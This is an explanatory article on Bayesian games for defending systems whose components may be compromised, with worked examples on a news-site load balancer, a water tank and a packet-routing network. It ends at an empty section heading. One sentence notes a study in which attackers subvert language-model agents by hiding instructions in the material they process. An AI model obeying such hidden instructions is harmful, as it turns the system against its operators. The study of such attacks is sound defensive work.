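# Bayesian games for defending systems whose components may be compromised

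## What is a Bayesian game, and why use one when parts of a system may be compromised?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several decision-makers affect one another's results and at least one of them doesn't know something important about the others. The economist John Harsanyi developed the theory in the 1960s. Security researchers use it because a defender often suspects that an attacker has got into a system but doesn't know which components (parts that can act, such as servers, valves and sensors) the attacker controls.

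Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical news website in *Engineering Secure Self-Adaptive Systems with Bayesian Games* (2021). A program called a load balancer divides incoming requests among three servers. Monitoring indicates a 20% probability that Server2 is compromised and a 50% probability that Server3 is. A compromised server discards every request it receives. A page with pictures and video earns 1.6 and a page of plain text earns 1. An overloaded server slows down, and the site incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the overload.

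Suppose 100 requests arrive. An operator who assumes all the servers are healthy splits the requests evenly and expects to earn 160, but the site earns only about 54 if both suspects are compromised. An operator who assumes both suspects are hostile sends everything to Server1, which at that load can do no better than serve plain text, earning 100 and incurring a penalty of 100, for a net of 0. When each outcome is weighted by its probability, the even split is worth about 123, and a split of 41, 39 and 20 is worth about 129. The operator needs the 20% and 50% probabilities to find that last split, and neither extreme assumption uses them.

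Real attacks also leave systems partly under the attacker's control. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes coordinated attacks on Polish wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant on 29 December 2025. The attackers damaged controller software and cut the farms' communication with the grid operator, but electricity production continued, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July 2026 an intrusion disabled industrial controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*. Treating everything as hostile burdens customers as well as utilities. Some of the utilities hit in that month's attacks took their systems offline, ran them by hand and told customers to boil their water, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems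 in multiple states has officials on edge*.

The figure of 129 for the website also assumes that a compromised server keeps discarding requests whatever the load balancer does. Li and colleagues warn that an average-case analysis may mislead a defender, because an attacker is trying to do as much harm as possible. Game theory is the standard tool for choices that depend on someone else's choices.

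### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In a game, each player has a set of actions. A payoff function gives each player a number for every combination of actions, and each player tries to make their own number as large as possible. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) gives a small example. An attacker inside a computer system either requests wider access rights or does nothing, and a defender either permits such requests or restricts them. If the attacker does nothing, both get zero. If the attacker makes a request and the defender permits it, the attacker gains and the defender loses. If the defender restricts it, the attacker loses and the defender gains.

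A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the access game, "restrict" for the defender and "do nothing" for the attacker form an equilibrium, because the attacker would lose by asking for access and the defender would gain nothing by switching to permitting it.

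In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The access game need not be zero-sum, since a thief may value stolen data at far less than the owner loses from the theft. Huang and Zhu suggest that a defender who does not know what the attacker wants can still assume a zero-sum game as a worst-case analysis.

The strategies so far have been pure, meaning that each names a definite action. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with stated probabilities. Suppose a defender has time to inspect one of two equally valuable servers, and an attacker can tamper with one. The attacker wants to choose the server the defender doesn't inspect, while the defender wants to inspect the server the attacker chooses, so there is no pure equilibrium. But if each side chooses by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing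 its own strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Nash built this theory for players who act independently and form no coalitions. His definition of equilibrium therefore requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players may still gain by changing together, which matters when a single attacker controls several components.

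### Harsanyi's lottery

In the access game, both sides know the payoffs. Huang and Zhu then drop that assumption and let the person who asks for wider access be either an attacker or a legitimate user who needs it for work. Refusing a legitimate user hurts both the user and the defender, so restricting everyone is no longer safe. If all gains and losses have size 1 and both kinds of user would ask, the defender should permit the request when the probability of facing an attacker is below one half.

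Before Harsanyi, game theory had no workable treatment of such cases. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, traced the trouble to an infinite regress. A player's choice depends on what that player believes about the opponent's payoffs, on what the player thinks the opponent believes about the player's own payoffs, and so on without end. For the website, the operator would need a belief about Server3, a belief about what the attacker thinks that belief is, and so on.

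Harsanyi modelled the players' uncertainty as a lottery. The game opens with a move by chance, called "Nature", which draws a type for every player. A type is a player's private characteristic, here healthy or compromised. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities, which form the common prior. Players who didn't know the rules of the game now know them completely and are uncertain only about the outcome of Nature's move. Game theorists already knew how to analyse hidden moves like this, as in a card game where nobody sees the other hands. In a sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond to equilibria of the original game.

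Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi another way to picture this, with a separate player for each possible type. The website would then have six players: the load balancer, Server1, a healthy and a compromised Server2, and a healthy and a compromised Server3. The lottery determines which of them take part, so each needs a good strategy in case it does.

The prior assigns a probability to each combination of types, so it captures how the types depend on one another. If the two suspect servers are compromised independently, with probabilities of 20% for Server2 and 50% for Server3, the probability that both are compromised is 10%. If they share a weakness, so that anyone able to break into Server2 can also break into Server3, that probability rises to 20%, even though the separate probabilities are unchanged. An attacker who holds Server2 can then be certain that Server3 is compromised too.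 A player's belief is the prior updated on what the player knows, starting with its own type.

The common prior is a strong assumption. Game theorists require it to be common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. An attacker who has taken over Server3 would have to know that the operator's estimate is 50%, even though that estimate may come from monitoring data the attacker has never seen. Harsanyi also considered players whose beliefs fit no common prior, and Selten's version of the game still works for them. The defender also has to obtain the probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), who extend the website study in *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems*, concede that the earlier method needed each component's compromise probability in advance and that these probabilities are difficult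 to obtain in practice.

Researchers differ in what they assign types to. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a hacker's type consists of intent (good or bad), skill and motivation. In *BG-FlipIn* (2025), the defender is unsure what a company insider wants. Li and colleagues assign types to the components themselves and do not model the attacker as a separate player. This suits partial compromise, because the healthy components can then work together against the compromised ones.

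### The formal definition

Li and colleagues define a Bayesian game as a tuple ⟨P, A, Θ, U, ρ⟩, in which

- P is the set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- A contains the actions available to each player, with aᵢ for an action of player i;
- Θ contains the possible types of each player, with θᵢ for the type of player i;
- U contains a payoff function uᵢ for each player, which depends on everyone's actions and everyone's types;
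- ρ is the prior, a joint probability distribution over types.

A strategy sᵢ now has to cover every type the player might turn out to have. A pure strategy names one action for each type (and for each thing the player may observe, if there is anything to observe), and a mixed strategy gives probabilities. The subscript −i stands for "everyone except player i", and a star marks an equilibrium strategy. A set of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every type θᵢ,

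sᵢ∗(θᵢ) ∈ arg max Σ ρ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · E[ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ]

Here "arg max" means the choices that make the expression after it as large as possible, and the sum runs over all combinations of the other players' types.

A player who knows its own type assigns a probability ρ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) to each combination of types the others might have. For each combination, it works out the average payoff E[uᵢ] from a possible choice when the others follow their equilibrium strategies for those types. It then weights these payoffs by their probabilities and adds them up. The equilibrium choice must have the highest total, and this must hold for all types of all players at once. This last condition makes an equilibrium hard to find, because each player's best choice depends on the others' choices, which are also unknown. At least one such equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many players, actions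 and types, and players may randomize over their actions.

### Whether to trust a sensor

Zhang and colleagues describe a water tank with a valve that lets water in, a pump that takes it out and an indicator that measures the level. The controller should keep the level near 800 mm. An attacker who sends the controller a false reading of 100 mm can make it keep the valve open and the pump off until the tank overflows.

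Suppose that acting on the reading is worth 10 if the sensor is healthy and −20 if it is compromised. The controller also has a safe fallback, such as manual operation, worth 4 in either case. Write p for the probability that the sensor is compromised. Trusting it is worth

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

on average, and this is more than 4 when p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1 trust is worth 7 and the controller should use the reading. At p = 0.5 it is worth −5 and the controller should fall back. The threshold depends on how good the fallback is: if manual operation were worth 7, the controller should stop trusting the sensor at p = 0.1.

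So far this is a gamble with one decision-maker, and p is all the controller needs to know. It becomes a game once the attacker can choose what a compromised sensor does. Let q be the probability that a compromised sensor sends a false reading, and let a true reading be worth 10 whoever controls the sensor. Trusting the sensor is then worth 10 − 30pq. Suppose a defender has learned from past incidents that compromised sensors send false readings 30% of the time, and assumes the attacker will keep to that rate. At p = 0.5, trust seems to be worth 5.5, so the defender uses the sensor. On these figures, the defender would keep trusting it until p reached about 0.67.

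A strategic attacker, who picks the most harmful action given the defence, would not falsify only 30% of readings. If the game is zero-sum and the controller trusts the sensor, the attacker does best by falsifying every reading, which makes trust worth −5 again. At p = 0.5, the controller therefore uses the fallback in every equilibrium and gets 4. The attacker's readings then have no effect, but the equilibrium holds only if the attacker's strategy is to falsify at least 40% of them. Otherwise the controller would do better by trusting the sensor. At p = 0.1, the controller trusts the sensor in equilibrium and the attacker falsifies every reading. Some attacks succeed, but the sensor is probably healthy, so the defender does better on average than it would by always using the fallback.

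Byzantine fault tolerance is an older method for building systems out of parts that engineers cannot fully trust. Named after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), it assumes a maximum number of faulty parts, allows those parts to do anything, and uses no probabilities. With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement when m of them are faulty. The guarantee lapses if the number of faulty parts exceeds the maximum. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) object in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that such designs also treat every machine as equally likely to fail. A Bayesian game offers no comparable guarantee, but it lets a defender treat a server with a 20% chance of being compromised differently from one with a 50% chance.

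## How is a system with suspect components written as a game?

A game with one suspect sensor is small enough to write by hand. But a treatment plant has many valves, pumps and sensors, and monitoring may flag different ones as suspect from day to day. Li and colleagues gave a general method for turning such a system into a Bayesian game, but they built each game manually. Zhang and colleagues automated the method, so software can generate a new game whenever the suspicions change.

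### Why each component is a player

Security researchers have more often used two players, a defender and an attacker. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 papers and found that most relied on a small set of standard models. In some, the defender chooses which machines to equip with intrusion detection, which scans logs for suspicious activity. In a game called FlipIt, the two sides fight for control of a system and the defender can't see who holds it.

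*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies the two-player form to simulated computer networks. In one of these networks, the machines are language-model agents, which the attacker can subvert by hiding instructions in the material they process.

Li and colleagues make every component a player and leave out a separate attacker, because they argue that a single defender is too coarse a model of partial compromise. In FlipIt, an attacker who succeeds gains the whole asset. But if an attacker jams the outlet pump of a water tank, the inlet valve can still close and prevent a flood.

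Zhang (2021), in *System Component-Level Self-Adaptations for Security via Bayesian Games*, describes this as a trade-off between detail and abstraction. Engineers can observe how a component behaves and list the ways it might misbehave, even when they know little about who is attacking. This helps because, as Collins and colleagues found, most models in the field cope badly with uncertainty about the attacker's identity, aims and abilities. With component types, the modeller doesn't need to know the attacker's identity, but still has to decide what a compromised component can do and what goal to assign it.

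A two-player model can contain detailed defences if the defender's list of actions covers every valve and pump. Lanier and colleagues do something like this, since each of their defender's strategies is a complete policy for the network. Li and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call their model more expressive than the two-player one. Its separate players do make it easier to track which component has which information. For example, if Server3 on the news website is healthy, it has that information and the load balancer does not. A single defender has to act on one body of information, unless the modeller adds rules about which parts of it each component may use.

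The extra detail makes the game large. Zhang and colleagues took 0.75 seconds to solve a game with five components and 99 seconds to solve one with eight. To keep the game manageable, they let each component act only once. Both teams concede that their models can't represent an advanced persistent threat, a capable attacker who keeps up a campaign over a long period.

### Healthy, suspect and compromised

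The method first describes the system without any attack, listing its components, the actions each can take, the connections they use to send messages, and the qualities the operator cares about, such as a steady water level. A description of the attack then adds the suspect components, what each could do under an attacker's control, the probability that the attack on each has succeeded, and the attacker's reward.

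A suspect component has two types, healthy and compromised, while a component that nobody suspects has only the healthy type. Li and colleagues note that a modeller can add further types if different attackers might control the same component. All the healthy components, including suspects that turn out to be healthy, form a coalition that tries to maximize system utility. Each compromised component pursues its own payoff independently, even if the same attacker has taken over several.

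The two versions differ slightly in what a compromised component may do. Li and colleagues let it choose both normal and malicious actions, so it could act normally for a while to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues restrict it to a separate list of attack actions. If that list has only one action, such as "keep the pump closed", the attacker's behaviour is fixed.

### From a diagram of the plant to a game tree

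A game tree shows the order of events. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, each branch is an action, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives the payoffs for the path leading to it. Zhang and colleagues generate the tree from the system's architecture graph, which has a dot for each component and an arrow for each connection.

The first step is to remove passive parts. A storage tank or a pipe makes no decisions while the plant is running, so it can't be a player. If two active components were connected only through a removed part, the software draws an arrow directly between them. It also merges interchangeable components, such as a pump and its standby, and marks the suspect components.

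Zhang and colleagues applied this to the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a room-sized but fully working treatment plant for security research. Its six stages contain many sensors, pumps, valves and tanks. Pruning leaves eight players, all valves or pumps.

The next step is to order the players with a topological sort, a standard procedure that lists the dots of a graph so that every arrow points from an earlier dot to a later one. In the single-tank example, one arrow runs from the level indicator to the valve, carrying the indicator's reading, and another runs from the valve to the pump, so the order is indicator, valve, pump. No such order exists if the arrows form a loop, and real control systems are full of loops. For example, the valve changes the water level, which the indicator then measures again. The game covers a single pass through that cycle, which fits the rule that each component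 acts only once.

The software then inserts a move by Nature immediately before each suspect. Suppose that valve MV101, at the inlet of the testbed, and pump P402, in its fourth stage, are under suspicion. The order of play becomes

Nature, MV101, P101, MV201, P302, MV302, Nature, P402, P501, MV501.

Nature's first move determines whether MV101 is compromised, and its second determines whether P402 is. In reality, an attacker would have taken over P402 before the other components acted, but placing the draw later makes no difference to those components because they can't observe its result.

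A component that acts after a suspect one may not know whether the suspect is compromised, so its choice in the game tree can't depend on that. Game theorists represent this with information sets. An information set is a group of nodes that the player who moves there can't tell apart, so the player must choose the same action, or the same random mixture of actions, at all of them. In a small game from Zhang and colleagues, a valve, MV101, has a 20% chance of being compromised, and a healthy pump, P101, acts after it. The pump can respond to whether the valve is open or closed, but not to whether it is compromised. The node where a healthy valve has closed and the node where a compromised valve has closed therefore belong to the same information set.

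In the equilibrium that Zhang and colleagues show for this game, a healthy MV101 opens and P101 switches on, while a compromised MV101 closes and P101 switches off, so the valve's action reveals its type. Before MV101 moves, P101 assigns a 20% probability that the valve is compromised. If the valve closes, the pump should raise that probability to 100%, because a healthy valve would have opened.

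### Dividing the system's utility

The leaves still need payoffs. Operators can usually score the whole system's performance, but it is much harder to say how much one valve contributes to that score. For a complicated plant, Zhang and colleagues run each combination of actions through a simulator, record results such as water levels and throughput, and use a formula written by experts to combine them into a single number, the system utility U₀.

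To divide it, both teams use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to share the gains of cooperation. Imagine that the components join the system one at a time, in random order. Each receives credit for the amount by which utility rises when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For component i in a group of n,

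φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out component i, including the empty one, which is worth 0. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the utility that S could achieve without the other components. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the utility i adds by joining S.

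Li and colleagues work through a case on the news website. Server2 and Server3 are both compromised and discard whatever they receive. The load balancer, which doesn't know this, sends 50 of the 100 requests to Server1 and 50 to Server2. Server1 serves plain text, so the site earns 50. The coalition has two members, the balancer and Server1, and its possible values are

- 50 for both together;
- 34 for Server1 alone, because without a balancer the requests scatter at random and about a third of them reach it;
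- 0 for the balancer alone, because nobody answers any requests.

If the balancer arrives first, it adds 0, and Server1 then adds 50. If Server1 arrives first, it adds 34, and the balancer then adds 16. The balancer's average is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and Server1's is (50 + 34)/2 = 42. Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole group, which here is 50.

Li and colleagues repeat this calculation for every outcome of the game, and the resulting payoffs can put a component's interest in conflict with the system's. Suppose the balancer sends 60 requests to Server1 instead. A page with pictures and video brings in more revenue than a page of text but takes 1.4 times as much computing, so it overloads Server1 more. On the website's figures, text would earn the site 56 after the penalty and multimedia about 50. But Server1's share also depends on what it could earn alone from its random third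 of the requests, which is 34 with text and about 54 with multimedia. Its share is therefore 45 with text and about 52 with multimedia. If Server1 maximised its own payoff, it would choose multimedia, and the site would earn about 6 less.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the Shapley values once and turning them into fixed percentages. A component that nobody suspects then receives

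uᵢ = U₀ · φᵢ / Σ φⱼ

where the sum covers all the components that nobody suspects. Server1 would now choose text, because a fixed percentage of 56 is more than the same percentage of 50.

They also change how to value a coalition. The components outside it choose their actions at random, with equal probabilities, and the members choose whatever gives the best average result. The water tank shows how this works. Zhang and colleagues give it four possible outcomes, which match the four combinations of valve and pump when the water is low:

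| Valve | Pump | Outcome | System utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Normal running | 30 |
| On | Closed | Tank overflows | −30 |
| Off | Open | Pump idles, with no water coming in | −15 |
| Off | Closed | Water supply stops | 0 |

If we consider only the valve and the pump, and both are healthy, they can achieve 30 together. The valve alone, facing a pump that opens or closes at random, averages 0 by turning on and −7.5 by turning off, so its value is 0. The pump alone averages 7.5 by opening and −15 by closing, so its value is 7.5. The Shapley values are 11.25 for the valve and 18.75 for the pump, or 37.5% and 62.5% of the total.

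As long as these percentages are positive, they do not affect how the components should act, because each component does best when system utility is highest, whether it receives a tenth of the total or half. Equal shares would therefore lead to the same equilibria without the need to value every coalition. A percentage of zero would give a component no reason to prefer any action, and a negative one would reward it for lowering system utility. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains groups of software agents to work together when Nature may secretly have made one of them an adversary. It gives all the cooperative agents one shared reward instead of dividing utility among them.

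### The payoff of a compromised component

If the operator knows what an attacker is after, Zhang and colleagues use that as the compromised component's payoff. Otherwise they assume that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, and set the payoff at

uᵢ = −U₀ / m

where m is the number of suspect components, including any that turn out to be healthy. A suspect that is in fact healthy receives U₀ divided by the number of components that nobody suspects.

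In the game with valve MV101 and pump P101, the valve is the only suspect and the pump is the only component above suspicion, so both divisors are 1. If the valve is healthy, system utility is 20 and each component receives 20. If it is compromised, the pump limits the damage and system utility is 17. The pump then receives 17 and the valve receives −17.

Li and colleagues use a different rule, under which the compromised components share the difference between the best result the site could have achieved and its actual result. In the load-balancer case, the best result is 160 and the actual one is 50, so the two compromised servers receive 55 each. Under the newer rule, they would receive −25 each. These payoffs differ by 80 whatever the players do, and adding a constant to a player's payoff never changes its best response, so the choice of rule doesn't affect how a compromised server behaves.

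Both teams call the game zero-sum, but under the newer rule the payoffs add up to zero only if every suspect is compromised. When MV101 is healthy, for instance, they add up to 40. The two sides' interests are still directly opposed, because higher system utility is good for the healthy components and bad for the compromised ones.

### The water tank with a suspect pump

In one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker tries to keep the tank's outlet pump closed. The indicator and the valve are above suspicion. Write p for the probability that the pump is compromised. The game then runs as follows:

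1. The indicator measures the water and sends the signal LOW or HIGH.
2. The valve receives the signal and turns on or off.
3. Nature makes the pump compromised with probability p and healthy with probability 1 − p.
4. A healthy pump opens or closes. A compromised pump can only close.

The tree has 12 leaves. There are four combinations of signal and valve setting, and each leads to two leaves if the pump is healthy and one if it is compromised. The indicator has one information set and the valve has two, one for each signal. The pump has eight, because it knows the signal, the valve's setting and its own type. The valve moves before Nature chooses the pump's type, so the order of play alone hides that type from the valve. If the indicator were the suspect, Nature would move first and the valve would need information sets that hide Nature's move.

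Suppose the signal is LOW. If the valve turns on, a healthy pump will open for a utility of 30, while a compromised pump will stay closed and the tank will overflow, for −30. If the valve turns off, a healthy pump will close too, because idling would cost 15, and a compromised pump is closed already. Utility is then 0 either way. Turning on is therefore worth

30(1 − p) − 30p = 30 − 60p

on average, against 0 for turning off. The valve should turn on if p is below 0.5 and turn off if it is above. At p = 0.2 turning on is worth 18. At p = 0.8, the value that Zhang and colleagues use when they introduce the example, it is worth −18, so the valve should accept a stopped supply to avoid the risk of a flood.

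Zhang and colleagues report the valve's strategy for the two extreme cases. With a healthy pump, the valve turns on when the signal is LOW and off when it is HIGH, but with a compromised pump, the valve stays off regardless of the signal.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the assumption that a compromised pump can only close. Suppose the attacker can also open it. If the valve turns on, the attacker still prefers to close the pump and cause a flood. But if the valve turns off, the attacker can now do harm by making the pump idle, so turning off is worth −15p instead of 0. The valve should then turn on when 30 − 60p > −15p, or p < 2/3. At p = 0.6, the right action changes from off to on because shutting the valve no longer prevents all harm.

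The tank also shows that separate players can reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose the pump is certainly healthy but its strategy is to stay closed whatever the valve does. The valve's best response is to turn off, since turning on would flood the tank. With the valve off, the pump gains nothing by opening, since it would only idle. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with a utility of 0, although the two could get 30 by changing together. A single defender in charge of both would turn on the valve and open the pump. Anyone using the component version therefore has to choose among its equilibria as well as find one.

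### Where the probabilities come from

Li and colleagues assume someone supplies the compromise probabilities, for example by combining possible attack scenarios with expert judgement. Engineers can also look for violations of a physical rule. If the water level in a tank is constant, inflow must equal outflow, so readings that break this rule suggest that something is compromised. But writing such rules requires detailed knowledge of the plant.

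Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network for each component. A neural network is a program that learns a pattern from examples by adjusting numbers called weights. Each network takes in 20 values describing the state of the plant's sensors, passes them through layers of 30 and 10 units, and outputs the probabilities that the component is compromised and that it isn't. Each has fewer than 1,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

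To train the predictor, Zhang and colleagues collected 5,000 records from a simulator of the Secure Water Treatment testbed and labelled each as normal running or a simulated attack on the component in question. Training took about ten minutes, and the trained predictor takes about two seconds to produce probabilities. Those probabilities reflect the mix of attacks and normal running in the simulated records, which may differ from the mix in a real plant.

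The software then treats a component as a suspect only if its predicted probability is above a cut-off. Suspects keep their predicted probabilities, and the software sets the rest to zero and treats those components as healthy. With a cut-off of 10%, a valve at 9% would have one type and no move by Nature, while a valve at 11% would have two types and add a branching point to the tree. A higher cut-off makes the game smaller, but the defence then covers fewer of the less likely attacks. Zhang and colleagues advise lowering the cut-off the more components an attacker could reach, down to zero if the attacker could reach all of them.

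Each network estimates the probability that its own component is compromised, and each move by Nature uses only that component's probability. The tree therefore treats compromises as independent. Harsanyi's prior could represent correlated compromises of two servers that share a weakness, but one probability per component can't.

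## How is a pure-strategy equilibrium computed?

Once the tree and payoffs are defined, a program still has to find strategies from which no component would gain by deviating. Li et al. and Zhang et al. both look for a pure equilibrium because it gives each component a definite instruction. Li et al. tried the search on a computer network small enough to solve by hand.

The network has seven nodes, N1 to N7, and N1 has to deliver a packet of data to N5. Utility is 10 minus the number of hops, where a hop is a move from one node to the next. If every node cooperates, the packet can take one of three routes:

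| Route | Hops | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| N1, N2, N5 | 2 | 8 |
| N1, N3, N4, N5 | 3 | 7 |
| N1, N3, N6, N7, N5 | 4 | 6 |

N2 and N4 are suspects. A compromised node may send the packet back to the node it came from, which then has to try its other neighbour. The trip there and back wastes two hops. If N4 sends the packet back to N3, N3 sends it on through N6 and N7, and it arrives after six hops, for a utility of 4.

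Let p be the probability that N2 is compromised and q the probability that N4 is, with the two events independent. Initially, let each healthy node's payoff be the system utility and each compromised node's payoff be the negative of that utility.

### Checking every combination

The simplest method is to list every combination of pure strategies and test each one for a profitable deviation. It helps to treat each type as a separate player, as in Selten's version of the game. Tutorial slides from the Gambit Project, which maintains widely used software for solving games, call this the agent form. They contrast it with the induced normal form, in which each original player chooses a complete plan with an action for each of their types.

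A component with two types and three actions has nine such plans, so testing one plan means comparing it with eight others. In the agent form, testing it means comparing each type's action with two others, for a total of four comparisons. With ten types, the test takes 59,048 comparisons, or 20 in the agent form. However, both forms have the same number of combinations to test, and as *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* points out, the number of plans each player has grows exponentially with the number of types.

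In the network, the healthy suspects, N6 and N7 simply pass the packet on towards N5. That leaves four players with a real choice:

- N1 chooses between N2 and N3;
- N3 chooses between N4 and N6;
- a compromised N2 passes the packet on or sends it back;
- a compromised N4 does the same.

There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In one of them, N1 uses N3, N3 uses N4, and both compromised nodes send packets back. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.2, the average utility of this combination is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. If N1 switched to N2, the packet would arrive in two hops with probability 0.6. Otherwise it would come back and take the route through N3, two hops late. The average would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (6.4 − 2) = 6.56, so N1 would switch and this combination isn't an equilibrium.

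Only one of the 16 passes the test. In it, N1 uses N2, N3 uses N4 if it receives the packet, and compromised nodes send packets back.

Testing one decision at a time can fail to rule out a false equilibrium if a player moves more than once, because the player may gain only by changing two moves together. In *Agent and standard notions of extensive form games*, the Gambit Project gives an example from a textbook by Roger Myerson. A search that tests single decisions returns two solutions, but in one of them a player could gain 1 by changing two decisions at once. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting each component act only once on any path through the tree. A component's decisions then lie on separate branches, so a combination of changes can help only if at least one of them helps on its own.

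### Working backwards

Backward induction starts with the last decisions in the tree and replaces each one with the value of its best action. The decisions just before them then become the last ones, and the process repeats. The method replaces each move by Nature with the probability-weighted average of the values that can follow it.

A compromised N4 sends the packet back because that gives the system 4, while passing it on would give 7. A compromised N2 does the same for the same reason. The behaviour Li and colleagues expect from these nodes is therefore also the most harmful choice a strategic attacker could make here.

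N3 gets 6 by using N6. By using N4 it gets

7(1 − q) + 4q = 7 − 3q

on average, which is more than 6 when q is below 1/3. The value of going through N3 is therefore

V = max(6, 7 − 3q).

N1 gets V by using N3. If it uses N2, it gets 8 when N2 is healthy and V − 2 when N2 is compromised, for an average of

8(1 − p) + p(V − 2) = 8 − p(10 − V).

This is more than V when

p < (8 − V)/(10 − V).

N1's threshold depends on how good its alternative is, so it depends on N4, a node that N1 never deals with directly:

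| q | N3 uses | V | N1 uses N2 if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N4 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | N4 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | N4 | 6.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | N4 | 6.1 | 0.49 |
| 1/3 or more | N6 | 6 | 0.50 |

(At q = 1/3 exactly, N3 could use either node.)

Li and colleagues solved the game on a grid of probabilities. They describe the plotted result as having a threshold of about 0.50 for N1 and about 0.35 for N3. A threshold of 1/3 would appear as 0.35 on a grid with steps of 0.05. The 0.50 threshold is right when N4 is fairly likely to be compromised, but too high when N4 is probably healthy. If q is 0 and p is just under 0.5, using N2 is worth about 6.5 and using N3 is worth 7, so a node that always switched at 0.50 could waste half a hop on average.

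These thresholds assume a common payoff. Li and colleagues instead divide the utility equally among the healthy nodes, so each gets a seventh if all are healthy, a sixth if one is compromised and a fifth if both suspects are. The number of sharers now depends on the types, and that changes N3's decision. Suppose N2 is certainly healthy. N3's average share is then

(1 − q) · 7/7 + q · 4/6 if it uses N4, and

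(1 − q) · 6/7 + q · 6/6 if it uses N6.

The first is larger only when q is below 0.30. If N2 is certainly compromised, the threshold is about 0.29. A compromised N4 receives no share of the utility, so N3's share is larger when N4 is compromised, and N3 gives those cases extra weight. This makes N3 slightly more cautious than is best for the system, though the loss is at most about a tenth of a hop. Similarly, N1's threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.46 when N3 uses N6. The reported 0.35 for N3 fits a common payoff better than it fits the division that Li and colleagues describe.

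Zhang and colleagues repeat the routing study with the same equal shares. The fixed percentages they introduce elsewhere in their paper would bring N3's threshold back to 1/3, since a fixed percentage doesn't depend on who is compromised.

Backward induction also solves the water tank game with a suspect pump, because the pump moves last and has all the information relevant to its choice. The method fails when valve MV101 is the suspect and pump P101 moves second. When the valve closes, the pump's best action may depend on the probability that the valve is compromised, which depends on how often healthy and compromised valves close. A program working backwards can't calculate that probability when it reaches the pump, because it hasn't yet computed the valve's strategy. It has to find both strategies together.

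### Repeated best responses

One way to compute a pure-strategy equilibrium is to start with a guess at every player's strategy. The program then repeatedly replaces each player's strategy with a best response to the others, and stops when no strategy changes. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) uses this method but finds equilibria with it only in some cases.

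On the network with p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the program needs only one round of switches. Suppose the first guess is that N1 uses N3, N3 uses N6, and compromised nodes pass packets on. N1 switches to N2, N3 switches to N4, and the two compromised nodes switch to sending packets back. No node can then gain by changing its choice, so the program has found the equilibrium without testing all 16 combinations.

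In other games the corrections never end. For example, when a defender can inspect only one of two servers, the attacker keeps switching to the uninspected server and the defender keeps following, because the game has no pure equilibrium.

A program can also cycle in a game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose that the tank's valve and pump are both healthy, the water is low, and each must choose without seeing what the other does. This game has two equilibria: "on and open", worth 30, and "off and closed", worth 0. The program starts with the valve on and the pump closed, which would flood the tank, and corrects both strategies at the same time. The valve turns off because the pump is closed, and the pump opens because the valve is on, which leaves the pump idling. The valve then turns on because the pump is open, and the pump closes because the valve is off, so both return to their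 starting strategies.

If the pump and valve take turns changing, the cycle disappears. Each change then raises their shared utility, which can't keep rising because the number of combinations is finite. They reach the equilibrium worth 30 if the pump changes first, and the one worth 0 if the valve does. Adding a compromised component removes the guarantee that the changes will stop, because its changes lower the utility that the others' changes raise.

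*Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023) gives a more systematic version for two-player games in which each player's best response is a threshold rule, such as "take the first action if my type is below 0.3". For each threshold the first player could use, the algorithm finds the second player's best response, and then the first player's best response to that. If this returns the original threshold, the two players' thresholds form a pure equilibrium. With 100 possible thresholds per player, the algorithm needs only 100 starting points, rather than one for each of the 10,000 pairs. It tries each starting point only once, so it can't get stuck in a cycle.

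### What Gambit offers

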